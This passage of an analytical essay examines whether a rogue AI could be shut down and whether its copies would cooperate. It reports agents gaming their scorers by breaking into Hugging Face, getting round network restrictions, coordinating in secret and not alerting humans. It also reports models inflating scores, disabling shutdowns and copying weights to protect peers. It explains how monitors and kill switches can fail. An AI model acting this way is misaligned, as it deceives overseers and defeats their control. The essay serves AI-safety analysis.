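| 6. Cut off grid electricity | Electricity company, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the building running, or the AI is also running abroad |

Colgan and colleagues illustrate the ladder with a mid-sized firm that licenses a leading model, adapts it for cyber operations and runs it in a rented part of a data centre. The AI breaks into several hundred organisations, including hospitals and electricity companies, and demands payments disguised as consulting fees. It also sends the firm false records, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The original developer can't stop it because the licence gave the developer no control over the adapted version or the machines it runs on.

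Six rungs offer less protection than they seem to, because their failures may not be independent. If each failed one time in ten, independently of the others, all six would fail only once in a million emergencies. But an AI that falsified the firm's records could defeat several of them together, since nobody cancels an account or calls a data centre about a problem they can't see. Colgan and colleagues make the same point about human failures. A developer may be unwilling or unable to act, or may have lost control of its own systems, and officials may be unable to agree that there is an emergency. A capable AI would try to cause all these failures at once by deceiving or threatening the people responsible.

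Even if the AI doesn't interfere, the developer may hesitate to shut it down because doing so would hurt the developer's business and the people who rely on the system. This makes the milder shutdown measures weaker than they seem, but they are still the most likely to work, because a developer doesn't need a judge's permission to turn off its own model.

### Electricity and the law

Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut off a data centre's electricity quickly enough to stop a rogue AI. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that the people who wrote the grid's rules never anticipated having to disconnect an industrial site quickly because its computers were harming people thousands of miles away. The authorities might eventually get a court order, but the AI could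 have copied itself elsewhere by then.

Legal obstacles would probably matter less in the gravest emergencies, and Colgan and colleagues accept that officials might quickly disregard them if civilisation were threatened. They are concerned with the less extreme case of a moderately dangerous AI in a known building, where the electricity company's lawyers would want to see an order before the company cut the power.

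Cutting the grid connection might not shut down a data centre anyway. Colgan and colleagues mention two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. During a heatwave in July 2026, the US Energy Department told data centres on the East Coast to use their backup generators (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). If the generators ran for a day, the AI could send out a 2-trillion-byte file of weights five times over an ordinary gigabit connection. Cutting the power would therefore be of little use unless someone had already disconnected the network.

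Disconnecting many data centres at once could also endanger the grid. Owens (2026), in *Data centers can vanish from the grid in seconds*, describes the sudden loss of more than 3 gigawatts of data centre demand in Virginia and calls for new reliability rules. Grid operators must balance supply and demand from second to second, so they would need warning before a large shutdown.

Congress could give officials clearer powers. But Colgan and colleagues complain that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop an AI and neglect how anyone would carry out the decision. *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* (O'Grady, 2026) raises a different objection to one bill, arguing that compulsory kill switches would endanger critical infrastructure. The Clipper Chip, which the American government promoted in the 1990s, encrypted messages but gave officials a way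 to read them. Critics feared that other people would exploit that access. A switch that lets the government turn off a hospital's AI might likewise let a hostile state turn it off.

In a footnote, Colgan and colleagues limit their analysis to AIs that can't quickly establish themselves somewhere else. Some agents seem able to move rapidly to almost any device. Even under a perfect law, cutting the power is unlikely to stop an AI that can move faster than people can find it and issue an order.

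### Three last resorts

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, assumed that a rogue AI had spread or was about to spread around the world, and that it was likely to cause a catastrophe very soon. He found three measures that the United States could take alone, at short notice and with global effect, but none looked reliable.

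One way to try to switch off an AI spread over many computers would be to explode nuclear warheads high above the ground. Each explosion produces an electromagnetic pulse, which creates sudden high voltages in wires and circuits. At full strength, the pulse would put 500 volts across a one-centimetre antenna, which could destroy the small components connected to it. But a building with metal walls and no windows would reduce the field to a tenth of its strength, and large data centres may be well shielded. Vermeer thinks nobody can know how much damage a pulse would do without setting one off.

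Vermeer estimates that one nuclear warhead would produce a strong electromagnetic pulse over about 100,000 square kilometres. It would take 50 to 100 warheads to cover the mainland United States, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. The pulses could wreck electricity grids and communications that people would need to fight the AI, while the AI might recover from backups. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate. He thinks that if officials knew which data centres the AI was using, they would do better to cut off the power there.

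Another possibility is to shut down the internet, so that the AI could not spread or coordinate its copies. The internet has no central switch, so the United States would need control of nearly all the companies that carry traffic between major networks, and most of these are probably based abroad. It might have more success with the domain name system, the directory that turns names such as a bank's web address into numbers, because nine of the twelve organisations that run the directory's main servers have their headquarters in the United States. But many other computers keep copies of the directory, so most names would keep working for about a day, and an AI could use the numbers directly.

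According to Vermeer, physically disconnecting the whole internet would be impossible in the time available, because there are more than a thousand exchanges where networks meet and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 or 20 largest exchanges and the most important cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but it would also disrupt payments, emergency services and industrial controls. The AI would still be running, and people would have to find and delete each copy without using the internet to organise the search.

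Vermeer's third option is to fight the AI with other AI. He describes "digital vermin", programs that would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power the rogue AI needs, and "hunter/killer AI", which would find and delete the rogue AI's copies. A hunter could run on whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to scavenge for computing power. But to keep up with a clever opponent, the hunter might need so much freedom that people would lose control of it too. Vermeer considers these tools more promising than an electromagnetic pulse or an internet shutdown, but highly speculative, since nobody has built one.

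He didn't consider local measures such as disconnecting a single data centre, so his paper doesn't show that an AI confined to a few sites would be hard to stop. It does undermine the idea that governments have a drastic measure to fall back on. Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026) notes that Claude and ChatGPT already run across several data centres, so an AI wouldn't have to start from one building.

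### The history of computer worms

Somebody has already used one self-spreading program to remove another. In August 2003 a worm called Blaster infected large numbers of Windows computers. Within days somebody released a second worm, Welchia, which broke into the same machines, deleted Blaster and tried to install Microsoft's patch. Welchia removed many copies of Blaster, but it also created so much traffic that it disrupted the US Navy's internal network and Air Canada's check-in desks. The people running those networks regarded it as another infection.

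The fight against Conficker shows how difficult it is to completely stop a program that has spread over many computers. This worm appeared in November 2008, a month after Microsoft released a fix for the weakness it exploited, and infected around 10 million computers. Security companies, universities and the organisations that manage web addresses formed a working group to stop it. The worm received its orders from web addresses that it generated every day, so the group worked out the addresses in advance and blocked or registered them. When Conficker's creators increased the number to 50,000 a day, the group persuaded registries in more than a hundred countries to help.

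The Conficker working group largely prevented the worm's creators from using the computers they had infected. Removing the worm was left to the computers' owners, many of whom never knew or cared that their machines were infected. Six years later, Conficker was still on about a million machines. In the terms used for AI, the group had stopped the service, but copies were still on those machines.

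Software spread over many computers is easier to remove if it is controlled from a central point. In January 2021 police in several countries seized the servers that controlled Emotet, a network of infected computers that criminals used to deliver other malicious software. The police used those servers to send the infected machines an update that uninstalled the Emotet software. But criminals had rebuilt the network by the end of the year, because nobody had destroyed the original program or arrested everyone who knew how to use it.

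A large AI would be much easier to find than a worm. Conficker took up less space than a photograph and ran unnoticed on old office computers, while the Qwen model that Air and colleagues used for most of their copying tests takes up 119 gigabytes and needs two H100s. Those cost $5 to $8 an hour to rent, and their owners are likely to notice if someone else is using them. But when the working group blocked Conficker's addresses, its creators had to adapt the worm themselves, whereas an AI might adapt without human help.

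Whether a worm or an AI spreads depends on how many new copies each copy makes before someone removes it. This number equals the attempts a copy makes each day, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the days the copy survives. The copies multiply until they run out of suitable machines if the number is above one, and die out if it stays below one.

Suppose each copy of an AI tries to break into one server an hour. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intruder, which would allow 240 attempts. The AI would spread if more than one attempt in 240 succeeded. If companies found intruders within a day, more than one attempt in 24 would have to succeed. Defenders could therefore stop the spread without reaching every copy at once, if they removed copies faster than new ones appeared. They would still have to find the last few copies, or the AI could start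 spreading again.

### A cabinet without a plan

Officials would have to make these decisions under pressure, and probably before they knew what they were facing. In 2025 RAND ran an exercise on this four times, with about 50 participants altogether, 17 of them current or former American officials. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the results. The participants played the president's senior national security advisers. In the scenario, a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible.

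The participants disagreed about how to respond because they disagreed about who was behind the attacks. If it was China, they wanted to prepare for war in the Taiwan Strait. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help in securing networks before the AI spread further. They couldn't do both, so an AI that wanted to delay a shutdown would have an obvious reason to make its attacks look like China's.

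A week later in the scenario, the participants learned that AI agents had caused the attack, had spread around the world and were taking over factories. Many thought it might already be almost impossible to respond effectively. In all four runs, they doubted that the government could shut down the affected machines on a wide scale. They asked for a way to shut down only the most dangerous ones, but didn't know which those were. Some suggested physical off switches, which an AI couldn't disable through software, and manual backups for essential services.

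Smith and colleagues wrote the AI's success into the scenario, so the exercise is not evidence that an AI could spread that far. It is better evidence about the government's preparedness, since people with national security experience had no plan for this situation and thought the United States hadn't done the work to make one. They agreed on a few measures that would help against any attacker, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and protecting military communications.

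### Which systems people can switch off today

People can easily stop most of today's AI systems. Whether a system is hard to stop depends more on who has its weights than on how intelligent it is.

| System | Stop the service | End every copy | Destroy all weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model on its developer's own or rented servers | Yes, quickly | Yes, if nobody has stolen the weights | Yes, if the developer also deletes its backups |
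| Closed model that a customer has adapted and runs itself | Yes, if the customer or data centre cooperates, otherwise slowly | Probably | The developer would also have to delete the original |
| Stolen weights on rented servers | Yes, once someone finds the servers | Only if someone finds all of them | Nobody could be sure |
| Open-weight model | Each user can stop their own | No | No |
| AI that has spread by itself to thousands of computers | In places | Unlikely with existing tools | No |

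No AI in the bottom row is known to exist. The most capable models are in the top row, because their developers keep the weights private. For these models, premise 5 isn't enough to support the argument, because one company controls all the machines that hold the copies. The company can stop them if its staff notice that something is wrong and are willing to act, and if the AI hasn't taken over the systems they would use.

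If someone stole an AI's weights, then within hours the developer would no longer be able to switch off every copy. The developer couldn't recall the stolen weights, and the police would have to search for machines that look like any other customer's. A thief would still need dozens of expensive chips to run a very large model, and investigators could look for those, but this clue becomes less useful each year as smaller models become more capable. According to Air and colleagues, the Qwen model that copied itself across four computers is small enough to run on a powerful gaming graphics card.

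Open-weight models are already impossible to shut down. In some of Air and colleagues' tests, the agent found the weights on Hugging Face and downloaded them instead of copying them from its own computer. Being unable to shut these models down has done little harm so far, because they have mostly done what their users wanted. But Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that the best open-weight models are at most a few months behind the best closed ones. If that gap persists, a model with abilities that only a few companies control today will be on thousands of private computers within a year, and no government will be able to delete every copy.

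## Whether the copies of an AI would stay united

An AI that nobody could switch off might still lose its power if its copies stopped working together. Premise 4 is that this would not happen, because the copies run from the same weights and so have the same goals. Until 2026 there was little evidence about how large numbers of copies behave when nobody is directing them, but OpenAI's agents have since provided some by accident.

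### Why copies might be loyal

Copies of an AI that already share the same goals would not have to be paid, frightened or persuaded that their cause is right in order to work together. A ruler has to use one of these methods to keep his generals loyal, and any of them can fail.

Copies might also avoid the coordination problem that keeps human rebels waiting for one another. Suppose two copies can't communicate, and each must decide whether to help with a plan. If both help, each gains 3, and if neither does, each gains 1. If only one helps, it gets nothing and the other gains 5. Two strangers would each do better by holding back, whatever the other did. But a copy might reason that the other has the same weights and faces the same choice, so it will probably decide the same way. If the probability that they choose alike is *r*, helping is worth 3*r* on average and holding back is worth *r*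 + 5(1 − *r*). Helping is better if *r* is above 5/7, about 71 per cent. Some decision theorists reject this reasoning because one copy's choice doesn't cause the other's.

Copies that think alike could also desert together. An argument that persuades one copy to abandon the plan may persuade all of them on the same day, whereas an army usually loses a few soldiers first, which gives its commanders some warning.

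### Identical goals can conflict

A model's behaviour depends on its weights and its input, such as its instructions, documents and a record of its work so far. Two copies that have spent a week on different jobs have read different things, so they may disagree about whether it is time to act against people, even if they agree on the reasons for doing so.

Two copies of an AI can want the same thing and still be enemies. Copies that all want a certain factory to run well have a common goal, but copies that each want to keep themselves running are in conflict if the servers have room for only half of them. Francis I of France reportedly joked that he and his rival Charles V agreed completely, since they both wanted Milan. Copies of one model can already end up on opposite sides of a negotiation, with one acting for the buyer and another for the seller.

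Premise 4 is true only if copies care about a common result much more than about themselves or their own tasks. Training won't necessarily produce such copies, because developers often score each copy on its own task.

### Twelve hundred agents and a message board

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best evidence so far. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is based on six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and written reasoning. OpenAI had given hacking exercises to tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for each other. Nearly all the agents in the attack were copies of one unreleased research model, and about 5 per cent were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

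Many of the agents had exercises they could not complete as instructed, so they looked for ways to cheat the program that scored them. In five days they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and assigned one another parts of the work. Some of them broke into Hugging Face, hoping to learn how the scoring worked. Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents using the board at the time soon joined in.

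Some agents ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing, so that the others could learn from the results. Several believed they had already spoiled that chance, so they had little to lose. One with plenty of computing budget left hesitated, then reasoned that its utility was "maybe already near zero" and agreed. Another tried to put off a promised experiment for two hours, but gave in when a third agent pressed it to keep its word. The agent that first proposed one kind of experiment cancelled its own attempt minutes before handing in its work, because it didn't want to risk failing.

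Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour, though they didn't have time to check its work carefully. The model classified 97 as interested in the scoring and 21 as interested in helping their peers or the group. One agent's pass didn't leave any other agent worse off, so a contest that only one of them could win would have been a much harder test of their unity.

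The agents also had trouble working together. Although they were near-identical copies, they needed rules and identity checks, as a human organisation does. They invented "holds" to stop agents from interfering with each other's work, but some agents ignored the holds. One agent proposed a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object and then went ahead. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 agents began using cryptographic signatures to prove who had written a message.

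But none of the 1,200 agents told a human. Many wrote that the attack went beyond what they were allowed to do, and one refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Between three and six considered alerting a human, but decided that it wasn't their job or saw no easy way to do it. If each agent had independently had a 1% chance of alerting someone, the chance of them all staying silent would have been about one in 170,000. The agents therefore probably shared a reluctance to report, or a belief that they couldn't. This is good evidence for premise 4, although OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in some situations, which may explain part of their behaviour.

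### The German wiki

OpenAI's agents had already used another message board that spring. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Byrd and colleagues, 2026) reports about 18,000 posts, mostly on a barely used, 25-year-old German-language programming wiki. *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the agents signed pages with names that showed their origin, such as "OpenAIResearcher". OpenAI later acknowledged the incident, according to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI admits to 'wiki incident'*.

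The agents had the harmless task of looking up answers on the web to a series of timed questions, usually five. OpenAI meant them to read the internet but not write to it, but they found a way to write. They began on 24 May by posting lists of useful links. On 16 June their activity jumped, and they started writing to one another, asking for answers and pooling results. Three days later an agent noticed that the site's administrator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, so it made a backup page whose name began with ZZZ. On 20 June another agent posted a way round OpenAI's network restrictions, and 14 minutes later a second agent reported that it had worked.

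The posts stopped abruptly on 22 June, apart from a few in early July. Computers linked to OpenAI had first visited the wiki on 21 June, and Von Arx and colleagues think the company intervened. If so, cooperation didn't protect the agents, because their developer still ran every copy.

Von Arx and colleagues could read only what the agents posted, so they had much less evidence about motives than Wijk and colleagues did. They don't know whether the task was part of training or testing. They believe these agents were a separate group from the ones that attacked Hugging Face, which would mean copies started cooperating without permission at least twice. Fortune (2026) reported a few days later that agents had used 12 more websites. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, expects more capable agents to create their own channels increasingly often, and worries that this will help them develop misaligned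 goals.

### Protecting and reporting other models

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* also tested whether models protect each other from being shut down. In one test, a model had to mark another AI's failing work, knowing that a low score would lead to that AI's shutdown. In another, the model had to move recent files off a server that was about to close. The other AI's weights were too old to qualify, and nobody had asked the model to save that AI.

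All eight models tested, from several developers, sometimes protected another AI. They inflated its score, disabled its shutdown or copied its weights to another server, at rates of up to 99 per cent. They did so even when they had information that the other AI had been uncooperative, but more often when it had been helpful.

Fortune (2026) quotes the researchers as suggesting that models may be averse to harming other agents in general or feel "something resembling AI solidarity". Other researchers later repeated some of the tests with four models, replacing the AI with a human employee who would lose their job. The models protected the employee about as much as they had protected the AI, which makes solidarity among AIs a less likely explanation. A model that bends the rules for any colleague might also bend them for the people it works with, which would make it harder for copies to conspire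 against those people.

AI models differ greatly in how often they inform on each other. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents worked in teams with a cheating teammate and then wrote a final report. Claude Opus mentioned the cheating in 90 per cent of its reports, and in 97 per cent when researchers had told it to expect an auditor. Claude Sonnet mentioned it in 87 per cent either way, and no other model did in more than 20 per cent. Overall, telling the models to expect an auditor made little difference.

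Whether premise 4 is true could depend on which developer made the model. If each of a million copies had a 90 per cent chance of reporting a plot, they could not keep it secret. But these agents already had to write a report, while those on OpenAI's message board would have had to find someone to tell. A model might also report a teammate for cheating but keep quiet about a plan whose goal it shares.

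### An AI with a dictator's problem

The standard argument for expecting misaligned AI can be rewritten with a dictator in place of the AI developer. To run a large country, he needs ministries and armies that can pursue results without constant instructions, and they will meet situations he didn't foresee. Fear and bribery are crude ways to make his subordinates loyal, and he can't watch them all. It seems to follow that they will inevitably overthrow him.

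Stalin, Mao and Franco all died in office, so this is false as a prediction about all dictators. But the difficulties are real, and an AI that delegates its work would have some of them too. On the Hugging Face attackers' message board, one agent with a large budget handed out hundreds of assignments to other agents, and those agents often passed parts of the work to others. Each agent that received work could misunderstand the plan or put its own task first.

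An AI that delegated only to copies of itself would have advantages no dictator has had. It could read every message the copies sent, and test a copy in a thousand simulated crises before trusting it with a real one. If a copy became unreliable, the AI could delete it and start another from the original weights. It would lose some of these advantages when it used workers that weren't copies, such as small, cheap models for routine jobs or specialised ones for controlling robots.

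If an AI built a more capable successor, the successor would have new weights, and the AI, like a human developer, might be unable to tell from tests alone whether it shared the AI's goals. The AI could avoid this risk by only making copies of itself, but then a rival might overtake it. If it built a successor it couldn't trust, some copies of the original AI might prefer to side with people.

### Captured copies

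People could also create defectors. If police seized one of a rogue AI's servers, experts could retrain the copy on it and put it back to work as a spy. Police could also question the copy thousands of times to find out how the other copies would respond to a threat or an offer. They could restart it after each session so that, unlike a captured human rebel, it couldn't remember the last interrogation and prepare for the next.

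The AI could try to detect altered copies by computing a fingerprint of their weights, a short code that changes if even one number in the weights does. But a copy on a distant server could send the correct fingerprint while running different weights. A cryptographic signature only proves that the sender has the secret key, which the police may have seized along with the server. Some chips can provide evidence of what software they are running, though the AI would then have to trust that nobody had tampered with the chips. Even a copy with the right weights might be working from false instructions.

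### How disloyal variants could spread

If copies come to differ, the ones that spread fastest may not be the most loyal. Mohseni analyses this with two variants of an AI that grow in proportion to the resources they keep. The aligned variant leaves a share *x*ₐ of its resources to people, and the misaligned variant keeps everything. Monitors catch a misaligned AI with probability *q* and take away a fraction σ (sigma) of its resources. The misaligned variant spreads if its expected loss, σ*q*, is less than *x*ₐ.

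Suppose the aligned variant leaves people 20 per cent of its resources and the misaligned variant keeps everything. Without monitors, the misaligned variant would grow 25 per cent relative to the aligned one in each round of growth. If it started as one AI in a thousand, it would be in the majority after 31 rounds. If monitors took half the resources of each misaligned AI they caught, they would have to catch more than 40 per cent of the misaligned AIs to stop the variant from spreading.

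Monitoring is harder if the monitors come from the population they watch, because misaligned monitors don't report their own kind. Suppose the monitors would catch 80 per cent if all of them were aligned. If half are misaligned, they catch only 40 per cent. In this example that is the tipping point, so the misaligned variant dies out if its share is below half and takes over if its share is above half. Mohseni therefore recommends choosing monitors from outside the population. Developers can also penalise a misaligned variant by retiring it, and customers can do so by no longer using it.

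A rogue AI would also face the problem of keeping its own copies committed to a common plan. Copies that kept computing power for their own tasks would have more resources to grow than copies that gave it to the plan. The AI would have to police them with other copies, which could also keep computing power for themselves.

However, this can happen only if copies vary and pass their differences on. A file of weights doesn't mutate when copied, as genes sometimes do, so the differences would have to come from retraining, from the records that copies inherit, or from human interference. If one copy decided which others to duplicate, a disloyal variant couldn't spread by hoarding resources. An AI that never changed its weights would be safest from this kind of rebellion, but would give up much of what it could gain by learning.

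### One flaw in every copy

In the 1840s much of Ireland's rural population lived on one variety of potato, the Lumper. Farmers grew new plants from pieces of old potatoes, so the crop was almost genetically identical. A blight that arrived in 1845 could therefore destroy nearly all of it, and about a million people died in the famine that followed.

An AI with many identical copies could be vulnerable to errors that disable all of them at once. Suppose each of a thousand copies has a 1% chance of a fatal error on a given day. If the errors are independent, about ten copies fail each day and the others can replace them. If the copies all fail in the same circumstances, none fails on most days, but about once in a hundred days they all do. The average number of failures is the same, but when all the copies fail together, none is left to repair the damage.

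The agents that attacked Hugging Face shared a mistake of this kind. Within hours of setting up the message board, they found a way to work out the answers to any of their exercises. But they had read a research paper about the exercises and believed that the scorer would check how they got each answer. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI wasn't using a scorer that did this, so the agents could have got perfect scores just by handing in the answers. Instead, hundreds of them spent days trying to fool a check that didn't exist. Each agent's run ended when it handed in its work, so those that finished couldn't easily come back and correct the others.

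People fighting a rogue AI could look for mistakes that its copies are likely to share. If they found a false message that made one copy stand down, they could send it to the others. The AI could protect itself by making its copies think differently, but the more they differed, the less it could count on their loyalty.

### AIs on the human side

If an AI's own copies won't defect, people could use other AIs to do some of what informers and mutinous soldiers do. These AIs could search for rogue copies, check suspicious records and refuse to carry out the rogue AI's orders.

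This would fail if the AIs on every side joined forces against people, as Karnofsky warned on Cold Takes. He thinks the outcome would then depend on how many AIs there are, and what resources they have, compared with humanity. Suppose AIs that obey people control 60 per cent of the world's AI computing power and rogue AIs control 40 per cent. If AIs with just over 10 per cent of the total changed sides, the rogue AIs would have the majority. People could shut down any disloyal AIs they noticed, but Karnofsky points out that people would then struggle to get much use from their own servers and robots.

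AIs from rival developers might not trust one another enough to cooperate in a takeover, because each would have trouble proving that it meant to share power afterward. But AIs with different weights can still cooperate. Copies of two OpenAI models took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

The investigation of that attack shows how hard it can be to find a trustworthy AI helper. Wijk and colleagues had far too much material to read themselves, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to analyse it. They didn't catch it lying, but they weren't confident they would have noticed if it had. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying. Mohseni's advice would favour a monitor from another developer, and the experiment on cheating teammates suggests that the choice of model could matter a lot. But if everyone chose the same model as their monitor, a single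 flaw in it could make all the monitors fail.

People could reduce the risk by giving the same task to a hundred separate copies that keep no memory of earlier work, and comparing their answers. Such copies would find it harder to plan together, although they might all make the same mistake. They would also have to stay separate, as OpenAI had intended its agents to do.

AIs on the human side would still be a poor substitute for human defectors if the danger came from a ruler whom those AIs always obeyed.
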